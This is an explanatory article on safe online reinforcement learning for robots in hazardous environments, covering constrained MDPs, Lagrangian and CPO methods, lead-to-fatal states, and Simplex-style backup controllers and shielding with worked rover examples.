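# Safe online reinforcement learning for robots in hazardous environments with limited models

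## What is online robot learning, and why is it hard in a hazardous place?

In online robot learning, a robot improves its behaviour using data it gathers while it operates. More commonly, engineers train a robot beforehand, and its behaviour stays fixed once it is deployed. Online learning is most useful where designers know least about the environment, such as on a slope of loose Martian soil or inside a building after an earthquake. But a robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes fail, and in such places a failure can destroy the robot or injure someone. Researchers in safe online learning look for ways to allow harmless mistakes while preventing disastrous ones, often with only a rough prediction of what the robot's actions will do.

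### Learning from reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores each result. The robot's state includes its position, speed, tilt and battery charge, along with anything relevant about its surroundings. Each action, such as a motor command, leads to a new state. A rover crossing a plain might gain reward for every metre of progress and lose a little for the energy it uses. A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it senses, and learning means changing the policy to collect more reward.

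Immediate reward is a poor guide, because a good action may pay off only later. Researchers therefore write the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a law that gives the probability of every next state. "Markov" means that this law depends only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. The goal is the policy π with the largest expected discounted return:

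J(π) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) = E( Σ γᵗrₜ )

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

A value function gives the return that a robot can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. An action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. If the robot knew the exact action values for the best policy, it would only have to pick the action with the highest value. But it has to estimate these values from experience, so it must explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) point out in *Safe Exploration in Finite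 Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that ordinary reinforcement learning tolerates any short-term loss during exploration for the sake of long-term gain. A robot cannot explore this way if a single unsafe action may break it.

Many learning robots use actor-critic methods, which train two functions together, usually neural networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a). For each recorded step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates highly. Many of these methods also store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 100 training runs with a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled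 race car. It describes the saving in data from this reuse as often tenfold. That matters a good deal on hardware, because a robot can collect data only as fast as it can move.

### Online or offline, with a model or without

In offline learning, a robot learns from a simulator or a fixed set of recordings. Most reinforcement learning in robotics is still offline, according to As and colleagues, and its results are limited by the quality of the simulator or recordings. Online learning continues on the robot itself and can correct errors left by offline learning. The two work well together, with a simulator supplying a starting policy that the robot adjusts on site. Learning from scratch on the real robot would be slow and, according to As and colleagues, probably highly unsafe.

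Methods also differ in their use of a model, which predicts how the robot's state will change after an action. In model-based learning, the robot or its training program uses these predictions to compare possible actions before taking one. The model may come from physics, data or both. Model-free learning adjusts the policy directly from the outcomes the robot experiences. This is attractive on unknown ground, such as mud, because no one has to write equations for how the ground behaves.

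Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, argue that model-free methods are poorly suited to safe exploration because they learn from reward, which need not reflect disasters at all. Even if a designer attaches a huge penalty to a crash, the robot learns nothing from that penalty until it has crashed or come close enough to trigger a milder one. With a model, the robot can recognise a dangerous state before reaching it, but only as reliably as the model predicts, and the models available for hazardous sites are often bad.

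### Why the models are limited

The textbook equation of motion for a walking robot relates its inertia, gravity and the effects of its own motion to motor torques, contact forces and outside disturbances. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) traces errors to nearly every part of this equation. For example, engineers treat motors as perfect sources of torque, which they are not, and the contact forces depend on ground that may give way.

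Soil is particularly hard to simulate. In *Explore Where It Matters*, Levy, Bouton and colleagues (2026) work with ERNEST, a 75 kg test rover whose powered suspension lets it shift its weight and crawl. They explain that the classical formulas for wheels on soil cover slip and sinkage but not how the ground yields, flows and changes shape during an aggressive manoeuvre. A simulator based on those formulas cannot reproduce a rover digging itself into a rut. More detailed soil simulators exist, but they run too slowly for reinforcement learning, which in this project used two simulated training sets of 54 and 74 million steps. Weak soil can end a mission, as it did when the Mars rover Spirit, which was not a learning robot, became permanently stuck.

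The robot changes too. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists wear, which alters stiffness and play in the joints, and temperature, which affects motors, batteries and sensors. A battery's voltage sags under load, so the robot's maximum torque falls just when it accelerates hard. Air turbulence is chaotic, and even a perfect model could not reproduce it in detail. Sensors also add errors. Depth readings become less certain with distance and tend to drop out where depth changes abruptly, such as at the edge of a cliff.

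### Why simulator training leaves work to do

A simulator is a model written as a program, so it can have all these errors too. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real robot behave. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, which is the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. For the physics, they measure the simulation-to-reality gap by comparing the simulator's predicted next state with the real one, averaged over the states and actions that occur in reality. This average can be small even when the error is large at a rarely visited spot, and on a hazardous site the robot may be lost at that spot.

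Simulation has still had great successes. Aljalbout and colleagues cite four-legged robots that cross rough terrain and racing drones that have beaten human champions. They also note that a simulator need not be exact if the policy tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. A common way to build this tolerance is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other quantities at random during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions. But someone has to choose that range, and *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how performance drops when a payload or a change in friction falls outside it. Dai, Yang and colleagues tested an adaptive method on two-legged robots in conditions including a load of 80% of the robot's weight and an oiled floor.

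Several recent trials show this drop in performance. In *TTT-Parkour* (2026), a general policy for crossing obstacles failed every time on most of the difficult shapes that its training had not included. Further training for each terrain raised success above 60% on most of the complex ones, but real obstacles wobbled and shifted in ways that the rigid simulation did not reproduce. A race car tested by As and colleagues parked correctly in simulation but often overshot its goal on the real floor. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a one-tenth-scale car was trained for 10 million steps in simulation, but the real car then drove jerkily, strayed too near the walls and crashed. After a little over 50,000 more steps of learning, it returned to roughly the simulated level of reward. That would take about 42 minutes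 if each step was one of its 20 control cycles per second.

Levy and colleagues deliberately prepared ERNEST badly, once without any slopes and once with only firm ground, and both versions got stuck on a real 15° slope of damp artificial Mars soil. The rover then reached the top by its third trial after the firm-ground preparation and by its fifth after the preparation without slopes. This is good evidence that a little real experience can make up for poor preparation. But in the failed trials, the rover got stuck in its own ruts or left the permitted area. People can dig a rover out of a laboratory slope, which nobody could do for Spirit on Mars.

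*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that a robot could first learn about dangers in simulation, but warns that some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary. Knowledge from simulation may also not transfer well. In work on walking robots, *SLowRL* (2026) reports that safety boundaries learned purely in simulation were often ineffective because they did not match real contact forces. Its method relied on a safe region designed by people.

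Continued training can also make a robot perform worse before it improves. A critic trained in simulation may overrate some actions in the real world. Training then pushes the actor towards those actions, which take the robot into states where the critic has even less data, and the errors grow. In a simulated race car, As and colleagues observed this pattern, which they call a downward spiral, after only a mild change in the physics. A robot that arrives with a decent policy may therefore get worse in its first hours on site, when it has the least experience of the dangers there.

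### States that are already lost

A fatal state is one that the robot must never reach. Mannucci and colleagues define it broadly: a crash is fatal, and so is an empty battery in the middle of a task, or harm to a person. They represent it by a function F(s) that equals 1 for fatal states and 0 for all others, and they keep it separate from reward, so that no amount of later reward can make up for a fatal state. (How certain a robot must be of avoiding such states is a question of its own.)

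Staying out of fatal states takes more than stopping short of them. Suppose a rover is driving at 2 m/s straight towards a drop that is too wide to steer around. Its brakes guarantee a deceleration of 1 m/s², and for simplicity let that also be the most they can deliver. The distance it needs to stop is

v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m.

At 1.5 m from the edge, the rover is upright, undamaged and on solid ground. But even with full braking, it reaches the edge at 1 m/s and goes over. The rover is in a lead-to-fatal state, which is not yet fatal but from which no action can prevent a fatal state.

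The idea comes from obstacle avoidance. In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama defined such a state as one from which a collision eventually follows whatever path the robot takes. Speed matters as much as position. The same rover at the same spot would be safe at 1 m/s, when it needs only half a metre to stop, but at 4 m/s it would need 8 m. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of LaValle's textbook on motion planning, gives a more extreme example, in which a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h is 2 m from a wall and would have to brake at nearly twenty times the acceleration of gravity to stop in time.

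The worst property of lead-to-fatal states for a learning robot is that they can look harmless. Mannucci and colleagues assume that the robot can get some warning of a nearby fatal state, perhaps from a sensor, but not of a lead-to-fatal one. A rover that needs 2 m to stop cannot stop in time if its detector picks up the edge from only 1 m away. A half-second delay before braking adds another metre to the stopping distance.

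Whether the rover is safe or lost also depends on the ground. If loose gravel halves the braking to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 4 m, and a rover 3 m from the edge goes from safe to lost at the same position and speed. It can test its brakes on level ground far from the drop, but the soil near the edge may be different. This makes a limited model especially dangerous near the drop, where an error that would slightly reduce reward on open ground can make the rover miss its last chance to brake in time.

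### Safety, learning speed and independence

A rover could avoid falling by never moving, but then it would not learn to drive. Mannucci and colleagues warn that overly cautious exploration can leave a controller unable to do its job even when a reasonably safe way exists. Limiting the rover to 0.5 m/s cuts its stopping distance to 12.5 cm, but it then covers a quarter as much ground per hour as it would at 2 m/s. It also collects no data on braking at that higher speed, which its work may require.

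Slow learning is itself a problem, because each extra trial uses energy and adds another chance of failure. Levy and colleagues write that a planetary rover can do little prolonged trial and error, partly because of limited energy, communication delays and narrow bandwidth. So they count the energy used before the first successful climb, including failed attempts, as a measure of what the learning requires.

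Human help can make learning safer and faster. In the experiments of As and colleagues, people reset the robots between attempts and handled safety, and the robot arm reached an almost perfect success rate in about ten minutes. Hazardous sites tend to rule out this kind of supervision. A radio signal from Earth takes minutes to reach Mars, but the rover at 2 m/s has two seconds to stop, so a person on Earth could not intervene in time.

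Engineers can replace some of the supervision with advance work, such as building a model by hand, designing a backup controller that takes over near danger, or marking out a safe region. All of these take skilled labour and rest on assumptions about a place the engineers may never have seen. A wide safety margin slows the robot's learning, but with a narrow one, a wrong guess about the soil can send the rover over the edge.

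## What counts as safe while the robot is still learning?

How wide a safety margin should be depends on what it has to guarantee. Researchers have defined that guarantee in several non-equivalent ways, and a rover can meet one definition and still drive off a cliff.

### Average cost, chance of failure and hard limits

Most work on safe reinforcement learning sets a budget for expected cost. The designer gives the robot a cost signal alongside the reward, such as a cost of 1 for every step a rover spends too close to a drop. This turns the Markov decision process into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

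maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) = E( Σ γᵗcₜ ) ≤ d

where cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the budget. A CMDP can include several costs, each with its own budget. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list variants, including a limit on the average cost per step.

A second kind of criterion limits the chance that anything goes wrong during a run. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

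P( sₜ is an allowed state at every step from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. One bad step spoils the whole run, and further bad steps make no difference.

A hard limit allows no failures. It requires c(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ) ≤ 0 at every step. Here c is now a measure such as the minimum permitted distance from the edge minus the actual distance, and wₜ is any disturbance, such as a gust of wind. This may not be enough, because a rover can be in a lead-to-fatal state before it has broken the limit. A stricter criterion therefore requires the robot to stay in a safe set, within which some known controller can keep it indefinitely.

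Suppose a policy takes a rover safely across a plain in 99 runs out of 100 and crashes it in the other. If a crash costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, the expected cost without discounting is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

The policy is well within an average-cost budget of 0.02. It also meets a probability limit with δ = 0.05, but not one with δ = 0.001. It fails the hard limit, and also the safe-set criterion, because the rover must have left the safe set before it crashed.

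An average can also hide how the cost is spread. If the budget allows an average of 10 steps per run too close to the edge, one rover could spend exactly 10 steps there in every run, while another spends none in 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth. Both meet the budget, but the chance of any violation in a given run is 100% for the first and 1% for the second. Averaging suits costs that build up gradually, such as motor wear, but it is a poor measure for falls. In training data for a simulated car in *Saute RL* (2022), one method had an average cost of about 17, but the cost was at least 53 in the worst tenth of its results and at least 73 in the worst hundredth.

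A tight enough budget can still enforce a probability limit, because the probability of at least one unsafe step in a run is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. If that expected number is at most 0.01, the run has at most a 1% chance of a violation. However, a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low expected number. The rover with one terrible run in 100 has a 1% chance of violation but averages 10 unsafe steps per run.

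### Three levels of safety

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety requirements into three levels:

- At Level III, the system is guaranteed to satisfy its constraints at every step.
- At Level II, it satisfies each constraint with at least a stated probability p.
- At Level I, the method only encourages it to satisfy them, for example through a penalty or a budget for expected cost.

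The CMDP, the standard formulation in safe reinforcement learning, therefore belongs to the weakest level. A robot often has constraints at more than one level, such as a hard limit on motor commands and a softer one on position.

A Level II probability means little without the period it covers. Brunke and colleagues apply p to each step. If a robot has a 99% chance of staying within its limits at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A Level III guarantee holds only under its assumptions, so a controller guaranteed to withstand every gust up to 10 m/s may fail at 12 m/s.

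### Being able to get home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety by whether the robot can return to where it started. They point out that most exploration algorithms assume a robot can eventually get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake, which is not true of a helicopter that crashes.

In their definition, a robot leaves a home state s₀ under an exploration policy, and at some time T an operator recalls it. The exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy π_r for which

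E( P( the robot reaches s₀ from s_T by following π_r ) ) ≥ p

The outer average covers everything the robot is unsure of, including where it will be at time T and what the terrain is like. The same return policy has to be used for every possible terrain. Suppose the rover is in a valley with two exits, one open and one a trap, and does not know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the rover has only an even chance of choosing it.

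Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that safety is a property of policies, not individual states, because the number of visits matters. A rover might reasonably cross a crumbling ledge once, but a policy that keeps crossing it will eventually lose the rover. Determining whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their method therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute but rejects some safe plans. Turchetta and colleagues later obtained similar guarantees with less computation.

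Moldovan and Abbeel tested the idea in simulation on a height map of a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars. Their simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so many slopes were one-way. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. They scored exploration by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy. The unconstrained rover scored 3,214, compared with 7,680 when it had to keep a 98% chance of getting home, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. On this terrain, at least, some caution helped the rover learn more, but too much limited its exploration. Guaranteeing a return was impossible. When the planner used only an average of the possible terrains, the rover did as badly as with no constraint, even with the 98% requirement.

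The criterion concerns only the journey home, however. A robot that injures someone and then drives back to its base has met it.

### Safe in the end, or safe throughout

Any of these criteria can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy the robot uses along the way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the stronger requirement for a CMDP as

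J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every m from 0 to k

where π₀ is the starting policy and π_k is the policy after k updates. In a simulator, usually only π_k matters, because a simulated crash breaks nothing. A robot that learns on site has to survive all the earlier policies as well.

Small risks add up over a training run. A robot with a 1% risk of crashing in each independent trial has a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 100 trials. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 trials would require a risk of about 1 in 100,000 in each trial.

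### Why a penalty in the reward is a weak safeguard

The simplest approach is to train the robot on r − λc, the reward minus a penalty with a fixed weight λ. But the robot can then learn to accept a risk whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose a rover earns 1 for each metre of progress and loses 100 if it crashes. A shortcut gains it 3 extra metres but carries a 1% risk of a crash. The expected gain is 3 − 0.01 × 100 = 2, so training favours the shortcut. With a penalty of 1,000, training would favour avoiding this shortcut but still favour taking one with the same gain and a 0.1% risk. If the penalty is high enough, the best policy may be to stand still.

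The right penalty weight can be hard to find. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe area. With a weight of 1, the robot violated the safety limit heavily, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Mestres and colleagues found that a penalty worked about as well as their own method on a squatting task if they chose the weight well. But the right weight varied widely between tasks, and they knew of no clear way to choose it in advance. Finding it by trial and error on a hazardous site would involve the failures the penalty is meant to prevent.

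### The Lagrangian method

Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. They combine the reward and the budget in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

Training changes the policy to increase L and changes the multiplier λ to decrease it. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates the expected cost J_C(π) from these records.
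3. It updates the multiplier to max( 0, λ + α( J_C(π) − d ) ), where α sets the speed of adjustment.
4. It trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and the next round begins.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The penalty rises while the cost exceeds its limit and can fall again once the policy brings the cost below that limit.

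The multiplier rises only after the robot has exceeded its cost budget. Suppose the budget is 10, α = 0.05 and the multiplier starts at 0. If the first five policies have costs of 30, 26, 18, 10 and 4, the multiplier goes to 1.0, 1.8, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.9. The first three policies exceed the budget. When the cost reaches 10, the multiplier is at its highest, so training keeps pushing the cost down and the policy becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls, and the cost can exceed the budget again.

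Stooke and colleagues explain this cycle with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. Integral control tends to overshoot and oscillate when it is badly tuned. Proofs that the method eventually reaches a policy within budget have also relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many violations. Stooke and colleagues reduced the swings in their simulations by adding terms for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between this version and the ordinary one on its own tasks, even after a lot of tuning.

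Starting with a high multiplier does not solve the problem either. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 on simple tasks, which kept the policies within their limits but could greatly reduce their reward. They also argue that after the multiplier falls, the robot may learn a new skill that requires a higher one again. Their simulated four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and then went far over it.

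More recent versions still violate their limits often. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured violations throughout training on two simulated driving tasks. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. With an ordinary multiplier, the violation rates were 68% and 81%. Their method, which estimates disturbances in the cost and corrects for them, lowered the rates to 42% and 47%. It also deliberately tolerates some excess cost early in training and gradually tightens the limit. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real site the robot might crash during that early period.

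### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an early attempt to keep every policy during training close to its limits. At each update, CPO uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of nearby policies. It then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted costs are within the limits, rather than relying on a multiplier that takes time to adjust. The predictions are reliable only for small changes, so CPO also keeps each update within a trust region, which limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change at once.

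If a policy still exceeds the cost limit, CPO can use the next update solely to reduce the cost. In simulated running and collecting tasks, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, and on the simplest tasks it matched the limit almost exactly.

"Close" is the most that the theory promises, however. Even with exact data, the cost of the next policy can be as high as

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

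where δ is now the size of the trust region and ε measures how much switching to the new policy for a single action could change the expected cost, in the state where it matters most. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the settings that Mestres and colleagues used when they tested CPO, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound tells the designer nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. In practice the program also works with estimates from limited data and with simplified equations, which can cause further violations. Achiam and colleagues recommend an extra safety margin for this reason.

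CPO later lost its lead. Stooke and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop it, noted that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in a 2019 comparison. In *GUARD* (2023), a set of simulated tests, Lagrangian methods also did better on safety than CPO and its relatives, which tended to keep rewards high at the expense of safety, particularly on robots with many joints.

### Robust safe gradient flow

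Mestres and colleagues take up the same aim with a method called robust safe gradient flow, extending a version from 2025. Let θ be the adjustable numbers in the policy, and let V(θ) be its expected cost minus the budget, so that V is negative when the policy is within budget. An ordinary update would move θ in whatever direction improves the reward. This method takes the nearest direction ξ that satisfies

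αV(θ) + ∇V(θ)·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

and then moves θ a small distance along it. The middle term is the predicted change in cost. If V is −2 and α is 0.1, the cost may rise at a rate of at most 0.2, less the last term, which is a reserve for errors in the prediction. At V = 0 the predicted cost may not rise at all, and if V is positive it has to fall. The policy can therefore improve quickly while it is well within budget, but has to slow down as it gets near the limit.

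If the program knew V and its gradient exactly, and took small enough steps, a policy that started within budget would stay there after every update. But it has to estimate both from trial runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cost then exceeds the budget by at most a fixed margin throughout training. The margin depends on the systematic and random errors in the estimates, and the random error shrinks as the number of runs grows. A policy that starts over budget moves towards the same margin. A designer who knows the margin can subtract it from the budget in advance.

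This guarantee is stronger than an ordinary Lagrangian method's, but it rests on several assumptions. The gradient of the cost must not change too abruptly, a permitted direction must exist at every update, the runs must be independent, and the estimates must have known bounds on their size and systematic error. The theorem limits only a policy's expected cost or its probability of failure, so an individual run can still be unsafe.

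The theorem also requires an enormous number of runs. For a policy with 100,000 adjustable numbers, a bound of 1 on each part of the gradient estimate, a tolerance of 0.1 for random error and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails at some point in 1,000 updates, it requires about 490 million runs per update. Mestres and colleagues trained a larger policy, for squatting, using 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each per update. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of runs or the step size, and that they have no tight estimate of the systematic error.

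Their tests therefore show how the method performs without its guarantee. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. When walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground and limit its tilt. Directly limiting the probability of failure tended to stall learning, so they instead set a tight cost budget designed to keep that probability to roughly 10% per run for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. In walking, the method led to far fewer violations than ordinary PPO, with similar final reward. In squatting, it was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. The drone's violation rate stayed low throughout training.

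All the learning took place in simulation. The walking policy alone needed about 520 million steps, which would take a single robot about four months at its 50 steps per second. Mestres and colleagues then transferred the finished policies to the real robots without further training, and the real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. This is good evidence that the method can produce a safer starting policy. But the violations during training occurred in simulation, and neither real robot had to stay safe while its policy was still changing.

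## How does a backup controller protect a learning robot?

Engineers can protect a learning robot by adding a simpler, trusted controller that takes over before a mistake becomes irreversible. The learning policy still controls the robot most of the time. It does not have to be safe itself, and can output dangerous actions, even often, because the robot does not carry them out.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe its three parts:

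- An advanced controller performs well but has no safety guarantee. In a learning robot, this is the policy that is still changing.
- A backup controller does less, and may only stop the robot, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A monitor checks the robot at every control step and decides which of the two controllers is in charge.

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). In the original version, once the system switched to the backup controller, the advanced controller stayed off until a person turned it back on. A robot that has to keep learning on its own needs a monitor that can also return control to the advanced controller.

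### The switching rule

The monitor allows an action only if the backup controller could still save the robot afterwards. To make this precise, call a state recoverable if the backup, starting from there, brings the robot into its safe set without passing through any forbidden state. Each control step goes as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
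3. If that state is recoverable, the robot carries out the action.
4. If not, the robot carries out the backup's action instead.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proves by induction that this rule preserves safety. Suppose the robot starts in a recoverable state and is in one at step t. If the monitor allows the learner's action, the next state is recoverable, because the monitor has just checked that. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup acts instead. Because the current state is recoverable, the backup has a safe route from it to the safe set. Its first action moves the robot one step along that route, or keeps it in the safe set if it is already there, so the next state is also recoverable. The robot is therefore in a recoverable state at every step, and since no recoverable state is forbidden, it never enters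 a forbidden one.

The proof holds for any learner, even an untrained or faulty one, as long as the monitor's predictions are right and the backup behaves as predicted.

Consider again the rover driving at 2 m/s towards a drop, with brakes that guarantee a deceleration of 1 m/s². Its backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The monitor runs every 0.1 s, and the learner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². During that step, the rover would travel

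2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m

and reach 2.1 m/s. It would then need 2.1²/(2 × 1) = 2.205 m to stop. The monitor therefore allows the action only if more than 0.205 + 2.205 = 2.41 m remain. Gentler actions need less room:

| Proposed action | Distance covered in the step | Speed afterwards | Distance then needed to stop | Room needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 0.205 m | 2.1 m/s | 2.205 m | 2.41 m |
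| Hold speed | 0.200 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.000 m | 2.20 m |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 0.195 m | 1.9 m/s | 1.805 m | 2.00 m |

As the robot nears the drop, the monitor first rules out accelerating, then holding speed, until only hard braking is left. Simplex is a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action. It replaces a rejected action with the backup controller's, while other safety filters change the proposed action as little as possible.

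If the monitor returned control as soon as the robot became recoverable under the learner, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. Phan and colleagues avoid this in a simulated rover by requiring more clearance to return to the learner than to stay with it. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover switches to the backup if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle, and returns to the learner only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The second distance does not affect safety, because the monitor still checks every action after the return.

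### What can serve as a backup

The simplest backup is a fixed policy that engineers write in advance. Nesti and colleagues used a standard linear controller as the backup for a real Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances on the end of a rotating arm. They estimated that the controller could return the pole to upright from any state inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1, where x contains the angles and angular speeds of the arm and pole, and the matrix P sets the ellipsoid's shape. A monitor switched from a neural network to the backup when xᵀPx reached 1, and switched back only when it fell below 0.1.

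On a real wheeled rover, Nesti and colleagues set the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. The backup limited the rover to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as it approached an obstacle, and stopped it if it came closer still. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup triggered a stop within 0.1 s. The paper illustrates such tests with single runs and gives no failure rate. Both neural networks had finished learning in simulation, so the tests show a backup protecting a fixed policy.

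A robot arm needs a backup that coordinates many joints. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, use a braking trajectory, a planned movement that ends with the whole robot at rest. Before each control interval, their program works through these steps:

1. A neural network chooses an acceleration for each joint from a range that respects the joint's limits on position, speed and acceleration, and on how abruptly the acceleration changes.
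2. The program adds a braking trajectory that could follow this movement.
3. It runs both in a physics simulator and looks for collisions and overloaded motors.
4. If it finds none, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise, the robot follows the braking trajectory that passed the check in an earlier interval.

The robot never leaves a safe resting position without a tested way to stop again. Simulated robots with up to four arms and more than 30 joints learned to reach for targets with this protection in place from their first random movements. A real industrial arm then ran a policy learned in simulation, and the checks ran in real time. The method requires knowing the positions and shapes of all obstacles.

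Bastani's model predictive shielding recomputes the backup's route at every step. The monitor simulates the learner's proposed action, followed by up to N steps of the backup policy, and rejects the action if the simulated robot does not reach the safe set within those steps. It can also reject the action if the computation takes too long, which reduces performance somewhat but keeps the safety proof valid. The monitor has to check only one route from the robot's current state, whereas verifying a policy in advance means covering every state it might encounter, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

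The backup in this method has two parts. A recovery policy brings the robot towards a resting point, and a second controller holds it there. Engineers can train the recovery policy by reinforcement learning, because the monitor relies on it only where the simulation shows that it succeeds. (Some other methods learn a backup without any model.)

Bastani tested shielding on a simulated cart that had to travel slowly to the right while keeping a pole within about 9° of upright. The policy, trained on runs of 200 steps, spent almost no time in safe states when it ran unshielded for 1,000 steps. The shielded version was safe throughout, as estimated from 100 random runs. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave the small region around a resting point. These results hold for a known, deterministic model, and the policies did not learn while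 running.

### Real-DRL: a backup that also teaches

Two related projects let the policy learn on a real robot while a backup controller protects the robot. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) calls the learner a student and the backup a teacher. When the robot gets near a safety boundary, the teacher takes over for a set number of steps, ten in the experiment with a real four-legged robot. The program also replaces the student's unsafe actions in the replay buffer with the teacher's. Cao and colleagues plotted five episodes from a series of 20, and the robot stayed within its limits in all five.

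*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) develops this design further. It gives each safety condition a limit, such as the largest permitted deviation from a target height. The student may control the robot only while every deviation is below a fraction η of its limit, with η between 0 and 1. If η is 0.6 and the height may deviate by 12 cm, the teacher takes over at 7.2 cm, which leaves a 4.8 cm buffer zone to allow for delays in sensing, computing and moving. The trigger uses the measured state and does not predict the result of the student's next action, so the buffer zone replaces the look-ahead in the basic rule.

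The teacher has a hand-built physics model and a single task, which is to bring the robot back inside the inner boundary. Suppose that it takes over at step k, when the robot's state is s(k), measured as a deviation from the desired state. It then does the following:

1. It sets a nearby target s* = χs(k), where χ is between 0 and 1, so that the target lies closer to the desired state.
2. It uses the latest measurements to update a linear model of how the error e = s − s* changes:

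   e(t + 1) = Ae(t) + Ba(t) + h(e(t))

Here a is the action, A and B are matrices from the physics model, and h is everything the model gets wrong. The backup controller solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a feedback rule a = Fe. It applies this rule until the robot is back inside the inner boundary, and then the student resumes.

The model of the four-legged robot treats it as one rigid body with forces acting at its feet. This leaves out a lot, including the masses of the moving legs.

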